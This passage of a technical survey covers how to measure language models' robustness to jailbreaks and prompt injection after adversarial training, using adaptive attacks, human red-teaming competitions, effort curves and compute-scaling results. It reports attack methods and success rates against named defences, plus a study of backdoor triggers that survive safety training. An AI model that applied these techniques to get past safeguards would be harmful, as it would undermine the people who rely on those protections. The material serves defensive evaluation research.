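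| A single large step beats many small ones | The longer search is probably getting stuck |
| Random guessing finds successes that the search missed | A directed search should do better than chance |
| Allowing bigger changes doesn't raise the success rate | The bigger set contains every attack in the smaller one |
| An attack with no limit on changes still fails | Unlimited changes can fool any classifier, so the attack itself isn't working |

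These signs need careful interpretation with language models because gradient attacks on text are weak to begin with. Rando and colleagues explain that an attacker can't change text in small steps, since it consists of separate tokens, and that the resulting searches do little better than random search. An attack that rewrites requests in fluent language can therefore beat GCG on an ordinary model without indicating a problem. A result is more suspicious when training changes which attack works better. In HarmBench, GCG did better than PAIR against Zephyr but far worse against R2D2. R2D2 may have learned to resist suffixes, or GCG's search may have stalled.

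In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked R2D2 again. They first worked out what kind of prompt it was sensitive to, then ran a random search that used the model's output probabilities but no gradients. The attack succeeded on all 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The best earlier result they cite for R2D2 was a 61% success rate, although on different requests.

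The new attack allowed up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts, or about 100,000 attempts per request, while a standard GCG run checks 256,000 candidates. Most of the difference in success rate therefore presumably came from fitting the attack to the model. The experiment can't show whether GCG's search had stalled, because the team changed both the prompt and the search method. But they also reached a 100% success rate on Mistral-7B, a model from the same family without R2D2's training, so their success rates show no benefit from that training.

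Running well-known attacks with their usual settings is a poor test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that researchers chose those settings to beat earlier defences, so the attacks may work badly on a new one. Developers who try to adapt the attack can also miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published image defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that evaluators have to tune the attack to each defence by hand.

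A model can also have a weakness that no reasonable search would find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a particular string appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove the behaviour with adversarial training. The failures on their test prompts disappeared, but the string still triggered the misbehaviour, so an evaluator who didn't know the string would have reported that the training had worked.

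The team planted this trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models contain such triggers. Attackers can sometimes recover planted strings. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a version of their random search to win a 2024 competition to find such strings, but they stress that prior knowledge about the strings was crucial for narrowing the search.

### Attacks on twelve published defences

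The largest test of this kind for language models is *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences. They used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient search, which was GCG in its original form. They used it on only one defence, because they consider such attacks unreliable on text.
- A language model that learned from experience. It proposed an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per target. The team updated its weights as it went. They started from a model with no safety training and gave it the methods section of the paper describing each defence.
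- An automated search, in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another scored the results from 1 to 10. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario.
- People. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The team checked by hand whether the attacks scored as successful had actually worked. The table gives the main results of the automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | Results |
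|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: 100%; Meta SecAlign: 96% |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: about 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works; Data Sentinel: the attacker could switch the model to another task, which it then did with over 80% accuracy |

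The results for the trained defences match what researchers had already seen with image models, where training against a fixed or weak set of changes to the input fails once the attacker adapts.

One limit of the study as evidence about adversarial training is that its attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences. The team chose whichever attack seemed most likely to beat each defence, and mostly used the benchmark from that defence's original paper. Circuit Breakers' 100% therefore doesn't show that it is worse than Meta SecAlign, at 96%.

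The team chose large budgets because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. For Circuit Breakers and StruQ, the published results also don't include the same attack on the model before training. They show that a determined attacker can break both defences, but not whether training made the models harder to attack.

Most importantly, the twelve defences did not include R2D2, CAT or MixAT, which all compute new attacks during training. That approach has had some success with images. The study gives a good reason to distrust low scores from fixed tests of CAT and MixAT, but it doesn't show that an adaptive attacker would break them 90% of the time.

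The search also had some trouble with stronger base models. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence. The team believes a larger budget would raise these figures, but they didn't test this.

### What people find

People broke every challenge in the competition. Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one person succeeded in each.

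The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so restarting it several times might have closed much of the gap. The safest conclusion is that an automated attack can miss weaknesses that a large, motivated group will find.

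This agrees with earlier evidence. Rando and colleagues cite *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) as a sign that people still find worse failures than automated methods do. Many human attacks build up over several messages or rely on persuasion, and a program that optimises one string at a time is unlikely to find them. On image classifiers, by contrast, gradient searches are fast and reliable, and they break defences far more effectively than any person could.

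Human testing is harder to use for a before-and-after comparison. In the competition, participants attacked the same task with and without Spotlighting. The share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% without the defence to 43.7% with it, and the share also rose for three of the other five models. Spotlighting may have made the models easier to attack, but we can't tell from these figures because participants differed in skill, put more effort into some challenges than others, and sometimes submitted the same kind of attempt repeatedly.

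For a fair comparison, testers should randomly assign people to models, hide which model is which and give everyone the same amount of time. If each person attacks both models, half should start with the trained one, because what people learn from the first model will help them attack the second.

### Learning from failures or just trying again

An adaptive attacker gets many attempts, and repeated attempts raise the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Jain and colleagues tried to separate the effect of learning from the effect of repetition. Their attackers had up to 15 rounds. In each round, the attacking model received its earlier attempts and the target's replies, while the target started a new conversation with no record of them.

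| Target | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. A tester who scored only the first round would have called all three models almost perfectly secure.

Repetition alone could explain much of the rise. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 14% of runs with 15 attempts would include at least one success. To test this, the team ran a control on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts per run but letting only some see their earlier attempts and the replies. The attackers with this memory succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and those without it succeeded in none of 36. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful, because the target had approved code that the attacker had already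 repaired. Even without those two, the difference is too large to be chance, so the attackers in these scenarios succeeded because they learned from their failures.

The target's memory also affected the results. In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers succeeded 57% of the time when the target started afresh each round, and 31% of the time when it could see the whole conversation. A model that remembers earlier attempts may recognise the attack. The tester should decide from the threat model whether the target keeps its memory, and use the same setting before and after training.

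### When the attacking model refuses or drifts

Most automated attacks use a language model to write the prompts, and that model usually has safety training of its own. If it refuses to write an attack, the target never receives one. A program that records the attempt as a failure then wrongly counts it as an attack the target resisted.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. At that rate, an attacker limited to 100 attempts delivers only about 15 attacks. If each delivered attack has a 3% chance of working, the measured success rate is 37%, whereas 100 delivered attacks would give 95%.

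A before-and-after comparison can still be valid when the attacking model sometimes refuses, provided it refuses equally often against both models, but the refusal rates may differ. Suppose that delivered attacks succeed 60% of the time against both models. If the attacking model refuses 10% of the time against the starting model and 50% of the time against the trained one, the measured success rates are 54% and 30%. Training seems to have cut the risk by almost half, although delivered attacks work just as well as before.

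Such a difference could plausibly arise if a trained model that refuses more firmly makes the attacker give up more often. Owiredu-Ashley trained an attacking model to stop refusing and ran it against three commercial models, in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The attacker still refused three times, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that something in Gemini's refusals may have triggered the attacker's remaining safety training. Three refusals are too few to establish this, but adversarial training does change how a model refuses.

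Attacking models can also stop attacking partway through a long conversation. In early runs of 30 rounds, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker began to copy the target's polite tone after about 15 rounds. By the end it was thanking the target for its insights and no longer asking for anything harmful. The target's scores would look increasingly safe in such a conversation because the attack had stopped. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the main experiment to ten rounds and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone, but the targets' refusals still became more consistent in later rounds. This could be because the targets became more cautious or because the attacker became weaker.

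The choice of attacking model can change the result a great deal even when the budget is fixed. Jain and colleagues ran 105 attacks for each combination of attacker and target.

| Attacker | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini look equally robust as targets when GPT-5.4 is the attacker, but Gemini looks more than three times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 when Gemini is the attacker. Jain and colleagues list the attackers' refusals as a limitation of the benchmark but don't say how much of these differences the refusals explain.

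A tester should log every prompt that the attacking model writes and have someone read a sample from late in the conversations. When the attacking model refuses to write an attack, the tester should retry, with another attacking model if necessary, until both targets have received the same number of real attacks on each request. Dropping the refused attempts from the total isn't enough, because the attacker probably refuses most often on the most harmful requests.

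### Running the comparison

A fair adaptive test repeats the whole process of attacking, and not just the final prompts, on both models.

1. Finish training before the test begins, and keep both models unchanged throughout.
2. Tell the attackers how the developers trained the model. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret, even if attackers can't see the weights.
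3. Adapt the attack to each model on a separate set of practice requests, with the same working time and the same number of trial settings for both.
4. Run every version of the attack afresh on both models, using the test requests and equal limits on queries, restarts and messages.
5. Replay each model's successful prompts on the other model.

The third and fourth steps prevent the choice of attack from deciding the result. Suppose a tester develops version A of an attack against the starting model, and it succeeds on 80% of requests to that model but 20% to the trained model. The tester develops version B against the trained model, and it succeeds on 50% of requests before training and 40% after. Training appears to have removed three quarters of the risk if the tester uses only version A, but a fifth if the tester uses only version B. With the more effective version for each model, the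 rates are 80% and 40%, so training halved the risk.

The replays in the last step can show that the new search is failing. If an old prompt works on a request where the search found nothing, the search missed a weakness, and the request counts as a success for the attacker.

Replays can also show how training changed a model's weaknesses. Attacks that Jain and colleagues found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays, but attacks found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Gemini seems to share most of the weaknesses found in GPT-5.4 and to have many others. If attacks found against a trained model usually worked on the original, but attacks found against the original rarely worked on the trained model, that would suggest training had removed weaknesses without adding many new ones. If attacks rarely transferred in either direction, training would have replaced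 old weaknesses with new ones. These conclusions would need more than a few successful prompts from each model, and the result for attacks found against GPT-5.4 comes from only 12 prompts.

### What a failed attack leaves open

No number of failed attacks can show that a model is secure, because a single working attack is enough to show that it's vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it deliberately may succeed.

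The number of possible prompts makes this worse. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. If GCG checks 256,000 of them and none of them works, nearly every suffix remains untested, along with every attack that isn't a suffix.

If an attack broke the starting model and several similar defences but failed on the trained model after weeks of adaptation, that failure is much better evidence of robustness than the failure of an attack that has never worked on anything. The write-up should therefore describe the unsuccessful attempts in enough detail for readers to judge how hard the attackers tried.

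A mathematical certificate goes further, because it covers every input in a stated set. If $f(x')$ is the model's response to input $x'$, and $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to an attacked prompt $x$ for request $q$, a certificate proves that

$$J\big(f(x'),\,q\big)=0\quad\text{for every } x'\in\mathcal{S}(x)$$

where $J$ is again the judge. Nobody has to trust the attackers' skill, and a new attack can't overturn the result as long as it stays within the set.

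A tester could prove this for a very small set by trying everything in it. If $x$ ends in a 20-token suffix and the attacker may replace any one of those tokens, there are about 640,000 variants. If the tester ran them all with random sampling turned off and the judge rejected every response, no attack of that kind would work on that prompt. Allowing two replacements raises the number to about 195 billion, and allowing three makes it far too large for anyone to check one by one.

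For images, researchers can sometimes prove robustness without checking each case, because the limit on pixel changes defines the set of possible attacks. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with such proofs out of their study. Rando and colleagues see little hope of equally principled defences for language models, since text lacks such a limit and harm has no formal definition. A proof for a language model would be wrong wherever the judge was wrong. It would also cover only the prompts and changes it specified, and not an attacker who paraphrased the request, translated it or spread it over several messages.

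## Measuring how much effort an attack takes

No realistic language model has such a proof, so it is safest to assume that a determined attacker will eventually break it. Success rates then no longer show which model is harder to break. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in nearly all 80 scenarios both before and after the training that produced Meta SecAlign. Those totals would be the same whether the trained model took one extra query to break or a thousand.

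Security engineers measure a system's work factor, the effort an attacker must spend to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models, using an example in which two models are asked to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, the attack success rate (ASR) is 100% for both, although the second model takes ten times as many attempts to break.

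Extra effort protects people only if it makes attackers give up, run out of money or get caught. Finding an attack can also take much more effort than reusing it. An expert might need a week to find a jailbreak that works on many requests, but anyone who sees it posted online can reuse it in minutes. A write-up should therefore make clear whether it measures the effort of finding a working attack or of using a known one.

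### Effort curves

An effort curve shows the share of requests broken so far against what the attacker has spent. The tester gives every request the same maximum budget, stops at the first success and records the cost. If $C_i$ is the cost at which request $i$ first succeeds, the curve is

$$F(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C_i\le c]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When cost means the number of attempts, this is the ASR at k for every k at once. Let $c(\tau)$ be the smallest cost at which the curve reaches a success rate of $\tau$. The gain from training is then a ratio of costs:

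$$G(\tau)=\frac{c_{\text{trained}}(\tau)}{c_{\text{start}}(\tau)}$$

A gain of 3 at $\tau=0.5$ means that an attacker has to spend three times as much to break half the requests.

The effort an attack takes can be measured in queries, computation or human time, depending on the threat model. Queries matter to a company that can limit or suspend accounts. Computation matters when attackers have downloaded the weights, and working time matters when skilled people write the attacks by hand. An attack can take little effort by one measure and a lot by another. For instance, a GCG step produces one new suffix, but the search runs the model on hundreds of candidates to choose it.

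The gain can depend heavily on $\tau$, because the curves for two models may cross. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that success rates rise smoothly with computation, and they fitted the rise with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

Here $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ is the amount of computation the attacker uses. The constant $b$ sets how vulnerable the model is to a small attack, and $a$ sets how quickly the odds of success grow as the attacker uses more computation. Suppose training lowers $b$ from −1 to −2 but raises $a$ from 0.5 to 1.

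| Attacker's computation (arbitrary units) | ASR, starting model | ASR, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 24% | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 91% |

In this invented case, reaching a 10% success rate takes the attacker nine times as much effort after training as before, while reaching 90% takes a ninth as much. A tester who published the change at only one success rate could report either result, and publishing both curves avoids this problem.

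### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was an early attempt to measure how much human effort an attack takes. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote one more, and a classifier was meant to block the new sentence if it described a character being injured. Attackers tried to get such a sentence past the classifier. The adversarially trained model was this small classifier, with 304 million parameters, rather than a chatbot.

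The team compared four versions of the classifier. They trained the baseline on ordinary story excerpts. The second version also trained on attacks that contractors had written by hand, the third added GPT-3's paraphrases of those attacks, and the fourth added attacks that contractors had made with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Each version trained on 166,210 examples, so extra data can't explain the differences between them.

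The four versions were indistinguishable on ordinary test data. Of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury. The baseline missed two of these and the later versions missed three, two and two, a difference well within chance.

The time that contractors needed to find a successful attack did separate them. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Baseline | Final version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
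| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) | 2.2 |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) | 2.0 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed, whether or not they had the tool. But contractors took 26 minutes to break the final version with the tool, not much longer than the 20 minutes they took to break the baseline without it. The tool cancelled most of the gain from training, so a time to success means little without a description of the attackers and their tools.

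The timing method is worth copying. In the main experiment, which used the tool, each contractor was given a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which one it was. Over 14 days, every contractor spent at least three days on each classifier. Contractors clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Two other people checked each attack, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that only 84% of the 1,584 submitted attacks contained an injury, so relying on the attackers' own verdicts would have inflated the number of successes by about a fifth.

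Ziegler and colleagues also tested earlier versions of the model with the attacks that contractors had found against the final version. These attacks worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that training left old weaknesses in place but added few new ones.

The time to success doesn't show how serious each failure was. A researcher rated ten attacks per version without knowing which classifier each had beaten, and found those against the final version somewhat milder. The worst attack on the baseline in that sample revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final version only implied a death. However, members of the research team found more direct injuries when they used the tool themselves, partly because they searched differently. The contractors' 26 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how long an expert would need to find a serious failure.

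Redwood was later more critical of the project. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), it concluded that the work had fallen well short of its aim, which was a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random samples or eliminated egregious failures. It had doubled the attack time, but this was a modest gain because contractors could still break the classifier in under an hour.

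### Total time divided by successes

Ziegler and colleagues estimated the time per success as $T/S$, where $T$ is the total time spent attacking a classifier and $S$ is the number of successful attacks. $T$ includes time spent on failed attempts because that time is part of the effort an attack takes.

The estimate has a simple justification. Suppose that attackers succeed at a constant rate of $r$ per minute, however long they have already worked. The probability of seeing $S$ successes in $T$ minutes is then proportional to

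$$r^{S}e^{-rT}$$

This is largest when $r=S/T$, so the best estimate of the average time per success is $T/S$.

Real attackers may not work at a constant rate, because they speed up as they learn a model's weaknesses and slow down when they run out of ideas. The tester can check for this by calculating $T/S$ separately for the early and late parts of the experiment. If the two figures differ a lot, the average depends on how long the experiment lasted, and the tester should publish the whole curve.

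The successes also have to be separate discoveries. Suppose an expert spends ten hours finding a jailbreak that works on one request, then adapts it to 19 more in three minutes each. The total is 657 minutes for 20 successes, or about 33 minutes per success, even though the first one took ten hours. The time to find the first working method should be reported separately from the time to reuse it.

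### Attackers who run out of time

When a test has a time limit, some attackers will run out of time before they succeed. Statisticians call these results censored, because the tester knows that success would have taken longer than the limit but not how much longer. Adversarial training should produce more censored results, so handling them badly can hide or distort the gain in robustness.

In a hypothetical test, ten attackers each spend up to two hours trying to break each model. Nine break the starting model, after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70, 80, 100 and 110 minutes. Four break the adversarially trained model, after 20, 40, 70 and 110 minutes.

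| Calculation | Starting model | Trained model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for successful attackers only | 57 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.1 times |
| Average, with unfinished attacks counted as 120 minutes | 63 minutes | 96 minutes | 1.5 times |
| Total time divided by successes | 70 minutes | 240 minutes | 3.4 times |

Averaging only the successful attackers' times leaves out the six people who failed to break the trained model, so it misses almost the whole gain. Counting each of their attacks as 120 minutes is better, but the average is still too low because they would all have needed longer. Dividing total time by the number of successes accounts for them correctly if the success rate is constant over time. The resulting 240-minute figure depends on that assumption, because nobody worked for more than two hours. The median doesn't need the assumption. It is 50 minutes for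 the starting model and more than 120 minutes for the trained model.

Attackers may also leave at different times, for reasons such as the end of a shift. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a trial, and they use the Kaplan–Meier survival curve:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

$\hat S(t)$ is the estimated share of attackers who would not yet have succeeded by time $t$. At each time $t_j$ when at least one attacker succeeds, $d_j$ is the number who succeed and $n_j$ is the number who were still trying just before then.

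Suppose ten attackers start and one succeeds after 20 minutes, so 90% have not yet succeeded. Three others stop after 30 minutes, leaving six. When one of the six succeeds after 40 minutes, the survival curve falls by a sixth, from 90% to 75%. Treating the three who left as if they had kept working without success would give 80%, which makes the model look more robust than the evidence supports. Subtracting the survival curve from 100% gives the effort curve.

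The method assumes that people who leave were as likely to succeed as those who stay. This is false if attackers quit because they are getting nowhere. If more of them quit when facing the trained model, those who remain will be the ones closest to succeeding, and the curve will understate the gain. Redwood's contractors found the work much more frustrating without the tool, so this could easily happen in a long test. Paying people for their time instead of for each success may help, and the tester should record why each person stopped.

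Automated attacks that reach a step limit have the same problem. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied retrievers, which find search results; rerankers, which order them; and reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during its training. Most of the attacks edited a bad text step by step until it outscored a good one or the attack reached 512 steps. The paper recorded each failed attack as taking 512 steps.

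One of these attacks, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, much as GCG does. Before adversarial training, it succeeded against a reward model 95.3% of the time and took 94 steps on average. After training on a combination of attacks, it succeeded 64.7% of the time and took 272 steps on average, a 2.9-fold increase in steps. Dividing total steps by successes gives about 98 steps before training and 420 after, a 4.3-fold increase. The capped average understates the improvement because more than a third of the attacks on the trained model reached the step limit.

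A low step limit can instead make the gain look too large. HotFlip succeeded every time against the retriever before and after the combined training, but the average number of steps rose by about 50%, from 16.2 to 24.2. A test that stopped after 20 steps would probably have shown a large drop in the ASR, while the full test showed none. Tamber and colleagues warn that small budgets can make a model look more robust than it is, and they chose a large budget to compare the number of edits.

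### How attack costs grow with training

The results so far compare one amount of adversarial training with none. Howe and colleagues studied what happens as the attacker and defender both use more compute. They tested two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so no judge was needed. However, the results may not carry over to chatbots, which can give a harmful reply in many ways.

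They adversarially trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. In each round, they attacked 200 examples using the current model, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. The GCG search grew from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last, because a weak search soon stopped finding successful attacks. To keep total computation similar across sizes, the largest models trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60.

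Adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training. On several tasks, the ASR fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But the ASR still rose steadily as the attacker used more computation. Before adversarial training, an attack on the spam task that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining computation succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The attacker was therefore using a tenth as much computation on one email as the developer had used for all of the adversarial training.

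To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of training. On logarithmic scales, the results lay close to straight lines, which correspond to

$$A=kD^{s}$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computation per input, $D$ is the developer's computation on adversarial training, $k$ is a constant and $s$ is the slope. With a slope of 1, doubling the training would double the cost of the attack. For every Pythia size on the spam task, the slope was below 1.

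If the slope $s$ were 0.5, for example, four times the training computation would multiply the attacker's effort by $4^{0.5}$, which is only 2. Multiplying the attacker's effort by ten would take 100 times as much training computation. In general, the developer has to multiply training computation by $2^{1/s}$ to double the attacker's effort.

A slope below 1 shows only that the developer gets diminishing returns from extra training compute. Attacking may still take more compute overall, because the developer trains the model once, while the attacker in this experiment has to use more compute for each input. For example, getting one spam email past a filter is much easier than getting a million different ones past it.

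Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same robustness, though each round took more computation. Their lines on the graph were also shifted in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computation than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and a better attack could shift all the lines back towards the attacker. The team notes that training on shifts to a model's internal numbers, which takes less computation than GCG, might improve the slope for the defender.

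The slopes also depend on the attack used in the test. Howe and colleagues trained the models on suffixes and then tested them with attacks that differed in method or position.

| Attack in the test | Did the robustness carry over? |
|---|---|
| BEAST, a weaker suffix search that needs no gradients | Yes, for all model sizes |
| GCG tokens inserted 90% of the way through the text | Mostly for large models; more slowly or only up to a point for some small ones |
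| GCG tokens placed before the text | Not reliably for any size |

Moving the same kind of attack from the end of the text to the beginning was enough to defeat the training. The prefix test is less certain than the others, because it was so demanding to run that the team used only one random seed. Still, the slopes were even worse for the defender when the attacker used a method or position that training had not covered. A developer who tested only suffix attacks would therefore overestimate how much effort an attack takes.

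### Computation needed to break half the requests

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in FLOPs, the basic arithmetic operations that a computer performs. A model with $N$ parameters needs roughly $2NL$ of them to process $L$ tokens. For an attack such as PAIR, the cost of each step is

$$c_{\text{PAIR}}=2N_ML_{\text{gen}}+2N_AL_A+2N_JL_J$$

The three terms cover the target model generating its reply, the attacking model writing the prompt and the judge reading the result. GCG has no attacking model, but it takes far more compute because each of its steps tests 128 candidate suffixes on the target.

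Let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests broken within $\lambda$ steps, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ the average computation spent per request by then, with each attack stopping when it succeeds. The summary measure is the average computation at which the attacker has broken half the requests:

$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda): R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\}$$

This average includes the requests that the attacker failed to break. The effort per success is $\bar C/R$, calculated the same way as total time divided by successes. When the success rate is exactly 50%, it is twice $C_{@0.5}$.

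One comparison is between Qwen3-4B, an open chat model, and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training by reinforcement learning that rewards safe replies. This is not adversarial training, but the measure works the same way for both. The table gives results in TFLOPs (trillions of operations) on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. The template attack picks at random from a set of known jailbreak formats.

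| Attack | Computation to break half, before | After | ASR within ten steps, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 37.6 | 59.1 | 96% | 74% |
| Templates | 24.2 | 29.4 | 83% | 84% |
| GCG | Not reached | 233.3 | 28% | 63% |

By this measure, safety training increased the effort needed for PAIR by 57% and for the template attack by 21%, although the template attack's ASR hardly changed. The safety-trained model was much weaker against GCG than the original model was. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because its training used prompts in ordinary language, which GCG's suffixes don't resemble. Any claim about how hard this model is to break would therefore have to specify the attack.

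Under PAIR, the two models' curves also crossed on HarmBench. The original model was more robust when the attacker put in little effort, but the safety-trained model was more robust once the effort passed a certain point. This is the reverse of the earlier invented example, in which training helped only against low-effort attacks.

The GCG experiment shows which model fails sooner, but not which would survive a full attack, because it ran for only ten steps and a standard run has 500. "Not reached" is therefore a censored result, meaning only that the attack had not succeeded by step ten. The published table marks it with an infinity sign, but the original model might well have broken later.

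The amounts of computation are also tiny. An A100 GPU can perform about 312 trillion operations a second at its theoretical peak, so even 59.1 TFLOPs would take about a fifth of a second. An increase of 57% would not deter anyone by itself. FLOPs are useful for comparing attacks that work in different ways, but for a chat service, the number of messages an attacker has to send probably matters more.

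Several choices in the accounting can change the result:

- The judge's computation counts towards the attack. When the target is a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter judge accounts for nearly all the cost of a template attack. A real attacker might just read the reply. The tester should give the cost with and without the judge.
- Bigger models cost more to run. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion versions of Qwen2.5, the computation GCG needed to break half of HarmBench's requests rose 20 times. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so much of the increase reflects its size and not its resistance.
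- The length of replies matters even when the two models are the same size. If training replaces long answers with short refusals, each failed attempt costs the attacker less, and the total could fall although the number of attempts rises.
- An attacker can search on a cheaper model. Suffixes that the team optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 broke 15% of HarmBench requests on Qwen3-8B. That attack never came close to half the requests, but it cost much less than searching on the target.

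An average can also hide which requests are easiest to break. Under the template attack on HarmBench, the computation needed to break half the requests in a category varied about fivefold for the safety-trained model. Harassment took the most computation and cybercrime the least. The model's resistance to harassment requests doesn't hinder an attacker who wants help with cybercrime, so the tester should publish a curve for each kind of harm.

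The measure can also show whether later training undoes a gain in robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released it after each stage of training. After the stage that taught the model to imitate good answers, PAIR got it to comply with fewer than half of the HarmBench requests within ten steps. After the next stage, which trained it to favour the better of two answers, PAIR needed 79.9 TFLOPs to reach half, and after the final stage, reinforcement learning, it needed 72.4. A developer who adds adversarial training partway through such a process should measure its effect again on the version that will be released.

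### Cheap stand-ins for real attacks

Full attacks are too slow to run on every version of a model during development, so a tester may want a cheaper measurement that predicts their cost. One candidate is the smallest shift in a prompt's embeddings that makes the model comply:

$$\epsilon^{*}(q)=\min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : J(f(e+\delta),q)=1\}$$

where $e$ is the list of embeddings for request $q$, $\delta$ is the shift, $f$ gives the model's response and $J$ is the judge. Gradients make such shifts quick to find. If the average $\epsilon^*$ rises after training, the model has become harder to push into compliance, at least by this route. The search may miss the smallest shift, so the measured value is an upper limit on the true one.

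Resistance to these shifts predicts resistance to some real attacks much better than to others. CAT, which trains on such shifts, made Zephyr resist GCG well but left it vulnerable to PAIR. For a model trained this way, $\epsilon^*$ is also close to the quantity that training tried to increase, so a high $\epsilon^*$ would be little better as evidence of robustness than a low ASR on the training attacks.

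Tamber and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how far this resistance carries over. They trained models on embedding shifts of different sizes and calculated the rank correlation between the strength of training and robustness to text attacks. A correlation of 1 would mean that stronger training always went with more robustness, and 0 no relationship. The text attacks included simple edits, such as swapping letters or deleting words, and fluent replacements, which were words that a language model considered plausible in context.

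| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| HotFlip | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Fluent replacements | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Inserted sentences | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |

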